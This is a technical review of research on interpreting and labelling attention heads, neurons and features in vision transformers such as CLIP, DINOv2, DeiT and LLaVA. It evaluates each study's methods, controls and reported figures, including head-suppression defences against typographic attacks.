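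The same procedure found candidate heads for age, but ablating them had weaker and less consistent effects. The study suggests that information about age is spread more widely through the model. Ablating a head biased towards one group can also push predictions towards another group, which leaves the model biased in a different direction. The researchers therefore recommend ablation for locating bias but not for removing it.

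## Can heads be labelled in vision transformers trained without text?

TextSpan relies on CLIP's joint space, which has vectors for both images and sentences. DINOv2 and DeiT have no such space because DINOv2 learned from images alone and DeiT learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 numbered classes. A head in either model may respond to stripes, but neither model has a vector for the word "striped" to compare with the head's output.

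One remedy is to train a text encoder afterwards. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces DINOv2's successor, describes freezing the vision model, adding two transformer layers on top of it, and training a text encoder to match images with captions. This connects the model's final output with text, but it doesn't give each head a vector in the shared space, because the two added layers are nonlinear and their output can't be split into a sum over heads.

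Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi use linear maps instead, in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (NeurIPS 2024). They split a model's output into one contribution per component, learn a map from each contribution into CLIP's space, and score each component's importance for a given property.

### Splitting the output of any architecture

The equations that split CLIP's output assume a plain vision transformer with a class token. Swin computes attention inside small windows and merges neighbouring patches along the way, MaxViT mixes attention with convolutions, and some models average all their tokens at the end. To avoid deriving new equations for each design, Balasubramanian and colleagues wrote RepDecompose, an algorithm that works on the computational graph, the program's record of every operation that led to the output. It starts at the output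 and goes backwards:

- At an addition, it follows both branches.
- At a linear operation, such as multiplication by a fixed matrix, it applies the operation to every term separately.
- At an operation that sums over tokens or heads, it keeps the summands apart.
- At a nonlinear operation, it stops and keeps the vector it finds there as one term.

Suppose a model averages two tokens at the end, and one head has written (2, 0) to the first token and (0, 4) to the second. Because averaging is linear, the head contributes (1, 0) + (0, 2) = (1, 2) to the average.

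The algorithm treats normalisation as fixed, as in the CLIP decomposition, and returns only direct contributions. It does not split MaxViT's convolutional blocks. Balasubramanian and colleagues keep the late components separate and add everything earlier into a single vector. This gives 65 components for the base-sized DeiT, DINO and DINOv2, which matches 12 heads and one MLP in each of the last five blocks. Swin has 134 components and MaxViT has 156.

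### A linear map for every component

For any photograph, the model's output is the sum of its components' contributions $c_i$, and CLIP produces a vector $z_{\text{CLIP}}$. Balasubramanian and colleagues train one linear map $f_i$ per component so that the mapped contributions add up to a vector with the same direction as $z_{\text{CLIP}}$. TextSpan can then process each $f_i(c_i)$ as it would the contribution of a CLIP head.

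A linear map could easily change what a head seems to do. Suppose a head's output varies by 3 units along a shape direction and by 1 along a texture direction. A map that multiplies shape by 0.2 and texture by 2 would turn these into 0.6 and 2, so TextSpan would describe a shape head as a texture head.

To prevent this, the researchers require the maps to preserve the order of lengths. If a vector $u$ is no longer than a vector $v$, then $f_i(u)$ must be no longer than $f_j(v)$, whichever components $i$ and $j$ the maps belong to. They prove that every map must then be orthogonal (a rotation or reflection), apart from one scaling factor that all the maps share. Their training objective, CompAlign, penalises departures from this:

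$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_i \big\| f_i^{T} f_i - I \big\|_F$$

The first term is the average cosine distance from CLIP's vector. The second is a penalty that is zero when every map is orthogonal. With $\lambda$ at 1/768, the penalty limits stretching but doesn't prevent it entirely. Training takes at most one pass through the ImageNet validation photographs and needs no labels.

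The penalty also affects how the maps divide credit between heads. Suppose heads A and B both write more when an image contains more stripes, each along its own direction. The maps could fit CLIP's vector perfectly by turning A's direction into "striped" and shrinking B's to zero, or the reverse, and that choice would decide which head gets the label. Orthogonal maps can't shrink anything, so the penalty favours turning both directions into "striped".

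### How many descriptions survive the map?

DeiT allows a direct test because its classification layer has a vector for each ImageNet class in DeiT's own space. TextSpan can therefore describe a component with ten class names without using CLIP. Balasubramanian and colleagues used these lists as the ground truth. They then mapped the components into CLIP's space, ran TextSpan with CLIP's text vectors for the same classes, and counted how many names matched.

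CompAlign recovered 18.5% of the names. Two random lists of ten would share 1% on average, so the maps carry information about the components. A single map shared by all components recovered 8%. Giving each component its own map raised this to 15.5%, and the orthogonality penalty added the remaining three points.

More than four in five names still failed to match. Exact matching is harsh, since it counts "bookstore" instead of "library" as a miss, but some misses are not so close. In the paper's example, the true list is about interiors, with a wardrobe, a medicine cabinet, a desk and a bathtub. The mapped list has a bathtub, a dining table and a filing cabinet, but also a snorkel, a red wolf, a Norwich terrier and a mushroom. The snorkel and the red wolf also appear in the list produced without the penalty. Since neither is on DeiT's own list, they probably come from the maps or from CLIP's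 space.

The test also covers only names of objects and animals. ImageNet has no class called "red" or "striped", so the result can't show whether the map preserves labels such as "colour" better or worse than those names.

### Scores instead of names

Balasubramanian and colleagues don't rely on TextSpan for their main results. They start from a property and give every component a score for it. For "pattern", they take the text vectors of phrases such as "striped pattern" and "checkered pattern" and make them perpendicular to one another, which gives directions $b_1$ to $b_k$. The score of component $i$ for property $p$ is

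$$s_{i,p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{corr}\Big( \big\langle f_i(c_i),\, b_j \big\rangle,\; \big\langle \sum_m f_m(c_m),\, b_j \big\rangle \Big)$$

with correlations computed over the ImageNet validation images. A component gets a high score if its contribution rises and falls with the whole representation along these directions. Some correlation is automatic, since each component is part of the total. If 66 unrelated components had equal variance, each would still score about 0.12.

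To check the scores, the researchers ranked the components a second way, by how closely each one's similarity to a phrase tracked CLIP's similarity to the same phrase. The average rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.68 in DeiT, 0.72 in DINO, 0.70 in DINOv2, 0.80 in Swin and 0.85 in MaxViT. Agreement was usually highest for locations and animals, and it was lowest for shape in DINOv2, at 0.51. But both rankings use the same maps and CLIP text vectors, so they could agree even if the maps were wrong.

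The scores suggest that giving each head a single label describes these models poorly. Many components encode the same property, particularly in the models trained on ImageNet. In Swin and MaxViT, no single component responds strongly to any property, but several together can encode one. To search for images by one property, the researchers needed about three components in the smaller models and about nine in Swin and MaxViT. CLIP appears to have more clearly specialised heads, but this contrast is tentative because the paper doesn't use a common standard to count specialised heads in CLIP and the other models.

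### Does the label describe the head or the map?

The maps learn whatever helps them reproduce CLIP's vector. Suppose striped animals in the training photographs usually stand in grass. A head that responds only to grass would then help predict the "striped" component of CLIP's vector, and its map could turn part of the grass direction into "striped". The orthogonality penalty wouldn't prevent this, because it preserves lengths and angles but doesn't determine which direction gets which word.

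CLIP may also associate images with words in ways that the other model doesn't. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) compares how CLIP and DINO process icons and reports that DINO is less sensitive to text drawn in the image. A DINO head labelled "letters" through CLIP would therefore need an independent check. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) connects vision encoders to language models and checks whether the features it reads out belong to the right part of the image. The result depends mainly on the vision encoder, but the same CLIP encoder did better with some language models than with others. The features found through a learned connection therefore depend partly on the model that the vision encoder is connected to.

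Balasubramanian and colleagues answer the objection with an image search that uses the maps only to choose components. For each property, they pick components that score much higher on it than on any other. They add up these components' unmapped contributions and retrieve the images with the most similar sums. For a handbag with a leopard print, the "pattern" components retrieved leopards, while the "fabric" components retrieved other glossy bags. The researchers conclude that the specialisation exists in the model and that the alignment doesn't create it.

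This is a good argument that the chosen groups differ in ways the map didn't create. It supports the names less strongly, because the evidence consists of examples and the researchers tuned the number of components separately for each image. A comparison with randomly chosen groups would show how often such a search finds a plausible match by chance.

In the Waterbirds experiment, they mean-ablated ten "location" components per model and also published the accuracy for each group. The table shows worst-group accuracy and the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between birds on their usual background and birds on the wrong one. The gap is calculated from the published group accuracies.

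| Model | Worst group | Gap for waterbirds | Gap for landbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7% → 74.4% | 41.3 → 6.8 | 41.4 → 11.3 |
| DeiT | 73.3% → 81.5% | 25.2 → 15.6 | 20.4 → 9.4 |
| DINO | 80.0% → 91.1% | 18.5 → 3.3 | 15.0 → 1.3 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7% → 97.8% | 2.7 → 0.8 | 2.9 → 1.9 |
| Swin | 83.4% → 87.1% | 15.5 → 11.8 | 10.1 → 7.1 |
| MaxViT | 77.7% → 81.4% | 16.3 → 12.8 | 19.3 → 12.9 |

The gap shrank for both kinds of bird in all six models, as expected if the label "location" is correct. It almost disappeared in DINO, which was trained without captions or class labels. It changed less in Swin and MaxViT, which is consistent with the finding that these models spread properties over more components, but could also be because ten components are a smaller share of these models.

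The experiment has no comparison with removing random heads, which can also raise worst-group accuracy. The paper also calls the procedure zero-shot without explaining how models with no text encoder classify the birds. If they classify them using the maps, the test isn't independent of the maps.

Heatmaps give some further support, because the maps were trained only on whole images but also work on the contributions of single patches. For DeiT, a heatmap of mapped contributions correctly classified 77.2% of pixels as object or background, compared with 73.1% for the best competing method. A stricter test of individual labels would be to train the maps towards two CLIP models with different training data and check which heads keep their labels.

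### Head Pursuit edits the language part of a multimodal model

Some models that generate text about images need no map into CLIP's space. They pass the vision encoder's output to a language model, which treats image patches as tokens alongside words. Each head in the language model writes to a residual stream, which the model turns into words using an unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row per vocabulary token, and those rows can serve as text directions.

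*Head Pursuit* (October 2025) uses them as the dictionary for simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, the older algorithm closely related to TextSpan. It chooses dictionary entries by absolute dot products instead of variances, and its descriptions are single tokens instead of whole sentences. The published version doesn't subtract the head's average output first, so something the head writes for every input can influence the choice.

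The method can also start from a concept. Given a list of colour words, it restricts the dictionary to the rows for those words and measures how much of each head's variance they explain, typically with 50 rounds. The heads with the largest shares count as the colour heads.

All of these heads belong to the language model, which is Mistral-7B in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the study's main multimodal model. The results therefore don't label any head of a vision transformer. The researchers found similar specialised heads in Mistral-7B without images, including one whose top tokens were months and another whose top tokens were numbers.

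To test the selection, they inverted the sign of the chosen heads' outputs while LLaVA classified images. Eight heads are 0.8% of the total, and 32 are about 3%. For comparison, they did the same to random heads from the same layers, excluding the chosen ones. The table gives accuracy as a share of the unedited model's, with the median of ten draws for the random heads.

| Dataset | 8 chosen heads | 32 chosen heads | 32 random heads |
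|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.78 | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| RESISC45 (aerial images) | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| DTD (textures) | 1.01 | 0.58 | 0.96 |

The control is stricter than in most of the CLIP experiments, and the chosen heads clearly matter more. But inverting an output changes it twice as much as removing it would, so these losses aren't comparable with those from ablation. The losses also don't show that LLaVA stopped recognising the images. The model has to answer with a class name, and a head that helps it write the word for a digit would be necessary even if the model had recognised the digit's shape perfectly.

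Inverting 16 colour heads reduced the number of colour words in captions to 18% of the original, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed at 91%. In one caption, a dachshund in a pink sweater became a dachshund in a sweater. Multiplying the outputs of 32 colour heads by five raised the number of colour words to 2.4 times the original. The effect also depends on how many heads are inverted. In Gemma3-12B, inverting eight heads cut colour words to 33%, but inverting 32 left them at 106% and lowered caption quality to 68%.

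### A measure that uses no words

Without relying on any of these connections to text, researchers can still test whether a head treats objects differently from backgrounds. He, Li and colleagues (2026) propose the SHS-Index for this in *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*. It needs only attention weights and images with outlined objects.

For each patch, they add up the attention it receives from all tokens in one head. They then compute how often a random object patch receives more than a random background patch, a quantity called the AUROC. Suppose two object patches receive 5 and 2, and two background patches receive 3 and 1. The object patch wins three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. A head that prefers backgrounds just as strongly has an AUROC of 0.25, and the score treats the two alike:

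$$\mathrm{SHS}_h = \max(\mathrm{AUROC}_h,\; 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_h)$$

The SHS-Index is the average over images, layers and heads. DINOv2 scores 0.626 and DINOv3 scores 0.642, close to the 0.638 of SigLIP2, which was trained with text. By this measure, heads can learn to separate objects from backgrounds without captions.

But a head could get a good score without recognising objects. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, averaged the attention maps of a model trained with DINOv2's method and found that most heads concentrate on the centre of the image. Photographers tend to put objects there, so a head that always attended to the centre would often score above 0.5. Nozawa and colleagues made heads focus on different regions by adding two training objectives, which reward selected heads for representing what is inside or outside a random box. Where heads attend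 therefore depends partly on the training objective, and it doesn't reveal what they write.

The main evidence that the SHS-Index measures something useful is its correlation with benchmark performance. He and colleagues trained eight vision encoders that differed only in their attention design, each with a small language model. After 8,000 training steps, the index correlated at 0.858 with average performance on 22 benchmarks (95% interval 0.51 to 0.98). After 10,000 steps, the correlation was 0.66 and no longer significant, although those results still include a scoring error on one benchmark that the researchers had corrected in the 8,000-step results. Each design had only one training run, and the encoder with the highest index wasn't the best performer.

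The index is better for comparing whole models than for ranking heads. In the encoder with full attention, mean-ablating the eight highest-scoring of 16 selected heads lowered average performance by 1.25 points, and ablating the eight lowest-scoring lowered it by 1.07. Ablating all 16 lowered performance by 13.1 points on a visual search task and by 16.7 on a text-reading task.

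## Is a single head the right unit to label?

Many of the 64 late heads in ViT-L/14 have TextSpan lists with no obvious theme. Gandelsman and colleagues offer three explanations: the head has no coherent property, the description pool lacks the right words, or several heads share a role that none of them has alone. They don't test these explanations, though each leads to a different prediction.

### Telling the explanations apart

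Principal components are computed without text, so they can reveal descriptions missing from the pool. A researcher could sort photographs along a head's first component and look at both ends. If the photographs at one end clearly share a feature that no sentence in the pool mentions, adding a sentence that describes it should bring the variance explained by the first description close to the variance explained by the first component.

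If heads share a role, their sum should be easier to describe than any one of them. Suppose $r$ measures how red an image is and $n$ measures how much of it is outdoors. Head A writes $(r, n)$ along the directions "red" and "outdoors", and head B writes $(r, -n)$. TextSpan would give each head a list that mixes descriptions of redness and outdoor scenes, but their sum is $(2r, 0)$, which varies only with redness. Finding such groups means searching many combinations, since 64 heads form 2,016 pairs and 41,664 groups of three.

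The hardest explanation to establish is that a head has no coherent property. Doing so requires ruling out the other two explanations, and a new pool of text descriptions could always include one that fits the head.

A head might also represent several properties, each of them clear. Photographs might differ along its first component in how snowy they are, and along its second in whether they contain numbers. The head's list of descriptions would be confusing only because one label has to cover both properties. In that case, the right unit to label would be smaller than a head.

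### How many directions a head uses

Basile and colleagues used two methods to estimate how many dimensions a head's outputs have. The first counts the principal components needed to explain 99% of the outputs' variance, and this count rises steadily from the early layers to the late ones. The second allows for outputs that lie on a curved surface, and its estimate peaks partway through the network and then falls.

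The two counts can differ because a single property may need several directions. Suppose a head's output moves around a circle as the hue of an image changes. The output depends on one number, the hue, but the circle spans two directions, so the first method counts two. TextSpan also works with directions, so it would need at least two descriptions for this property.

One experiment in the same paper keeps only the components that explain 90% of each head's variance. In OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, this leaves about 13,200 components across 384 heads, an average of roughly 34 per head out of a possible 64. The number is probably higher for late heads, since the linear count grows with depth.

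A head can use 34 directions without having 34 unrelated roles. A shape head, for example, needs different directions for arches, triangles and ovals. But five descriptions are a small sample of such a head's output, even when they agree with each other.

Basile and colleagues also compared each head's components on ImageNet with its components on 13 other image collections. In the early layers, the components were almost identical across all the collections. In the last layers, only a few heads stood out for each collection, and the descriptions of those heads fitted its images. L22.H7, the seasons head, stood out on collections with a lot of scenery.

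L23.H10, which Gandelsman and colleagues labelled "counting", stood out on two digit datasets, MNIST and SVHN. Every MNIST image shows a single handwritten digit, so the number of objects hardly varies. This suggests that the head responds to written numbers, although it may also respond to quantity.

### Labelling neurons

An MLP neuron is a much smaller unit than a head. Neurons act mainly through later heads, so Gandelsman and colleagues labelled these indirect, or second-order, effects in their 2024 study.

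A neuron's output can pass through many heads, and each head can map it to a different direction. Yet ImageNet accuracy barely fell when every neuron's second-order effect in a layer of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 was replaced with its projection onto a single direction, plus a constant. In layer 9, the first principal component explained 48.2% of the variance of these effects. For late heads in the large models, the first component explains about 10%, though the models and image sets differ.

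The next step was to approximate each neuron's direction as a weighted sum of up to 128 text vectors. Many neurons combined unrelated things. The top descriptions for neuron 2914 in layer 9 include a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. A list built from single words instead of sentences includes "yacht" and "cabriolet". The photographs on which the neuron has the largest effects show both cars and boats.

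These combinations predict some of CLIP's mistakes. For pairs of classes such as dog and deer, the researchers found neurons that push the answer from one class to the other, and collected words from the neurons' descriptions that have no obvious connection to either class. An image generator then drew pictures of the correct class together with the misleading objects. On the dog and deer task, an average of 22.7 out of 100 pictures fooled CLIP, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons and 3.3 when they were chosen for their similarity to the difference between the classes. On the four other tasks, the neuron method fooled CLIP with between 5.3 and 8.0 pictures out of 100. The method is far from reliable, but it did better than every alternative on all five tasks.

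The second-order analysis leaves out changes in where later heads attend, so a neuron that acts mostly through those changes would get a misleading label or none.

### Labelling pairs of neurons and heads

Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, argue that a model has too few heads for the number of concepts it learns, so each head must encode several. They studied versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a ResNet, a convolutional network. The encoder's output can't be split into one term per layer because a nonlinear step follows each block, but the final stage is an attention layer that can be split.

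That stage receives a grid of image positions, each with one activation per neuron. Let $z_{i,n}$ be the activation of neuron $n$ at position $i$, $a_i^h$ the attention weight that head $h$ gives the position, and $W^{n,h}$ the row of the head's matrix that belongs to the neuron. The image representation is then

$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = \sum_{n}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} a_i^{h}(I)\, z_{i,n}(I)\, W^{n,h}$$

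Summing over positions gives one vector for each neuron-head pair. Suppose a neuron is active at only one position, with activation 2. Head A gives that position a weight of 0.5 and has the row (1, 0), while head B gives it a weight of 0.1 and has the row (0, 1). The neuron contributes (1, 0) through head A and (0, 0.2) through head B.

Bu and Gandelsman report that a single direction per neuron-head pair preserves the full ImageNet accuracy of 70.7%, while a single direction per neuron gives 66.9%. The first result follows from the formula, although they present it as a finding. The row $W^{n,h}$ is fixed after training and the image only determines the number that multiplies it, so each pair's contribution always lies along one direction. The second result is more informative because it shows that different heads send the same neuron's output in different directions, and that this matters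 for classification.

The pairs are also sparse, which the formula doesn't guarantee. When Bu and Gandelsman kept the same 20% of pairs for every image and replaced the rest with their averages, accuracy fell by only about 5%.

The best example of a narrower role is neuron 624, which responds to butterflies. Together with head 21, it responds most to clothing with butterflies on it. But the name "butterfly clothing" comes from the photographs. The pair's top words are "butterfly", "roses" (with a negative weight) and "grizzlies", none of which refers to clothes.

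Bu and Gandelsman acknowledge that many pairs still combine several concepts, but they point out that far more pairs than neurons have tightly clustered top images. That comparison uses raw counts, and there are many more pairs than neurons, so it doesn't show that a typical pair is clearer than a typical neuron.

The argument about the number of concepts is also weaker than it seems, because a head can encode a hundred concepts and still fit one label if they are all shapes. It would need a different label, or several, only if the concepts had nothing in common.

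### Heads that respond to written text

Some of the best evidence for labelling whole heads comes from images with misleading text. In a typographic attack, someone adds a word such as "Goose" to a picture of a cat, and CLIP may then classify the picture as a goose.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, searched OpenCLIP models for heads that attend to text in images. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured, for each head, what share of the class token's attention to the patches fell on the text. Most heads showed no preference for the text, but for a few in the second half of the network the share was very high.

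The highest-scoring head in ViT-B, L6.H5, also responded to text that the researchers hadn't added. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, its attention to the patches fell into two groups, low and high. When the researchers inspected the high group, they found watermarks and copyright tags.

Hufe and colleagues then switched off heads one at a time, starting with the highest score. They skipped any head whose removal didn't help on images with misleading text, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by one percentage point. To switch off a head, they set its contribution to the class token to zero and left the patch tokens alone.

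The final groups contained at most 10.1% of a model's heads. Accuracy rose by up to 22.06 points on an artificial test set and by up to 31 points on Disentangling, a small set of photographs with handwritten labels. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose slightly in ViT-B and fell by less than a point in the other four models, although ViT-L lost 1.74 points on a collection of aircraft images.

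A head can attend to text without writing anything about it. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) criticize the attention score for this reason in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* and examine the heads' outputs instead.

### A sparse dictionary for each head

Liu and colleagues use sparse dictionary learning, which rewrites a vector as a combination of a few entries from a long list of learned features. Normally one encoder processes a whole layer. Here every head gets its own:

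$$z = \sigma\big(\mathrm{Concat}(W_1 x_1, \dots, W_h x_h) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \bar{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $x_i$ is the output of head $i$ before the layer combines its heads, and $W_i$ is that head's encoder. The function $\sigma$ sets all but the 128 largest values to zero, so $z$ lists the few active features. A shared decoder uses these features to predict the attention layer's full output. Each feature receives input from only one head, so the researchers know which head it belongs to. They trained these dictionaries on ImageNet photographs, without labels, for the last 20% of each model's layers.

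They then scored every feature in two ways. The Clarity Score takes the $N$ images that activate feature $c$ most and averages their similarity in CLIP's joint space:

$$\mathrm{CS}(c) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \cos\big(\mathrm{CLIP}(I_i),\, \mathrm{CLIP}(I_j)\big)$$

If three images have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8. A feature for Siamese cats scores high because its top images are similar. A feature for written text may score low because its top images include a camera lens, a book cover and a street sign.

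The second measure, the Text Attribution Score, uses images to which the researchers added text at a known place. For each token it calculates how much the feature's activation would grow if the head attended to that token slightly more:

$$\nabla_{s} b_c = a \odot (g_c - b_c)$$

Here $a$ holds the attention weights, $g_c$ measures how well each token's content matches the feature, and $b_c$ is the attention-weighted average of that match. The score is the average of the positive values over the text patches. A normalised version divides the score by the sum of the score and the average over all other patches.

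Suppose a text patch, an object patch and a background patch have attention weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and their match scores with the feature are 4, 3 and 0. The weighted average score is 2.8, so the three gradients are 0.48, 0.08 and −0.56. The negative gradient is set to zero. The text patch then has a value of 0.48 and the other two patches average 0.04, which gives a normalised score of 0.48/(0.48 + 0.04) ≈ 0.92.

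A head's score is the average over its features. Liu and colleagues selected heads with an unusually low Clarity Score or an unusually high Text Attribution Score for their layer. In these heads, they moved all of the class token's attention from the patches to the class token itself.

### What the 46.9% gain means

The paper reports an improvement of "up to 46.9%" on images with misleading text, with a loss of up to 1% on ordinary images. The improvement is in percentage points and is the largest of many results: with heads chosen by the Clarity Score, ViT-H/14's accuracy on Disentangling rose from 39.4% to 86.2%. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 160 images, so the gain would be about 75 more correct answers.

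The 1% drop is an average over five models. The largest drop was 3.3 points, for ViT-bigG/14. A variant that suppresses a head only when its output is unusually large for an ordinary image reduced this drop to 0.4 points and kept most of the gain.

The table shows average accuracy over the five models. The attention score is Hufe and colleagues' method, and the table includes both their published results and those from Liu and colleagues' rerun.

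| Heads chosen by | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Text-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Attention score, rerun | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Attention score, original | 81.0% | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% | – |
| Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Text Attribution Score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

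The new scores are clearly ahead only on Disentangling and on ImageNet-100-Text-D, which Liu and colleagues made themselves. On PAINT, the original figures for the attention score are slightly better. The comparison on Disentangling is also doubtful. The results for the new scores are multiples of 1/160 and those for the attention score are multiples of 1/180, so the two methods apparently ran on different versions of the test.

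The control with random heads is stronger than most in this field. For each model, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets from the same late layers, each with as many heads as they had selected by Clarity Score. On images with misleading text, the random sets produced average changes ranging from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, while the selected heads produced gains of 12.8 to 23.3. The selected heads beat even the best random set in all five models, though by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG/14. Random sets also did far more damage on ordinary images, with average losses of 3.9 to 11.6 points.

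The selected heads matter for these errors, but calling them "text-reading" may overstate what they do. Replacing the added words with scrambled letters produced a similar ranking of heads (a correlation of 0.98 in ViT-B/16 and 0.79 in ViT-H/14). The heads seem to respond to the look of writing, whether or not it forms words. In ViT-B/16, a plain border in place of the text predicted the effect of removing a head almost as well as real text did, so some of that model's text heads may respond only to the edges of pictures.

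Text in images can distort the Clarity Score, because the score measures similarity in CLIP's space, where two unrelated pictures move closer together if they contain the same word. When only five different words appeared across the scoring images, the score's correlation with the measured effect of removing each head fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.28 to zero in ViT-H/14. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, which was trained without captions, avoided the problem.

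### Useful to remove, but not a single feature

The per-head dictionary can't show that features naturally belong to single heads, because it restricts each feature to one head by design. Liu and colleagues also trained ordinary dictionaries of the same size, in which a feature could draw on every head in the layer. These features were spread widely across heads, and the head that contributed most to a feature accounted for only 10% to 14% of it on average, not much more than the 6% to 8% expected by chance. The ordinary dictionaries also reconstructed the layer's output more accurately.

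This fits the explanation that heads share roles, although a dictionary may also merge unrelated things to save space. The text heads also show signs of sharing roles. In ViT-B/16, the features of L10.H7 picked out the word "cauliflower" in one picture but missed "pot" in another, and L11.H11 did roughly the reverse.

The dictionaries weren't necessary for finding the text heads. In both models tested, ranking heads by their gradients, with no dictionary, predicted the effect of removing them better than the Text Attribution Score did. Giving each head its own dictionary did make the Clarity Score a better predictor. In ViT-B/16, its correlation with the measured effects was 0.71 with per-head dictionaries and 0.49 with ordinary ones.

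Liu and colleagues selected text heads and object heads from the extremes and left the heads in between unassigned. A head's average response to text can also be the same whether all its features respond weakly or half respond strongly and half don't respond at all.

The dictionaries do help with one of the puzzling heads, L21.H5 in ViT-L/14, whose TextSpan descriptions have no common theme. One of its dictionary features has a Clarity Score of 0.78, and the images that most strongly activate it show a coherent group of objects, so a head without a theme can still contain a clear feature. L22.H6, the animal head, also has a clear object feature, so the two methods agree on that head.

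Basile and colleagues most directly compare adjusting whole heads with adjusting the directions inside them. They adapted OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 to ten classification tasks by reweighting its parts. The table gives the average accuracy and the accuracy on two of the tasks, house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB).

| What the final sum contains | Average | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, unchanged | 70% | 41% | 56% |
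| 5% of heads, chosen at random | 33% | 24% | 20% |
| 5% of heads, chosen for the task | 73% | 53% | 55% |
| All heads, one learned weight each | 84% | 70% | 75% |
| All heads, one learned weight per principal component | 91% | 85% | 92% |

About 19 heads chosen with labelled examples do slightly better than the full model, so choosing whole heads works well. Weighting the components separately works much better, which suggests that many heads contain both useful and distracting directions for the same task. Some of the improvement could come from having about 13,200 adjustable weights instead of 384. But the number of weights doesn't fully explain it, because a linear map applied to the final image vector has 590,000 weights and reached only 75% on SVHN. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* attributes this low score to information that is present in specialised heads but is diluted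 when the model adds all the outputs together.

How much it matters that a head carries several features depends on which of them the task requires. Suppressing the text heads barely reduces performance on ordinary photographs because recognising an object such as a cat rarely requires reading. The loss could be large on a task such as reading street signs, but Liu and colleagues didn't measure it.

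The benefit also shrinks when a language model uses the vision encoder's patch tokens, with or without the class token. Hufe and colleagues warn that text information can still pass through those tokens. Liu and colleagues adapted their method to the vision encoder of Gemma-3 12B by setting the selected heads' whole output to zero. On the easiest set of questions about pictures with misleading text, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 51.7%, while removing the same number of random heads raised it to 51.8%.
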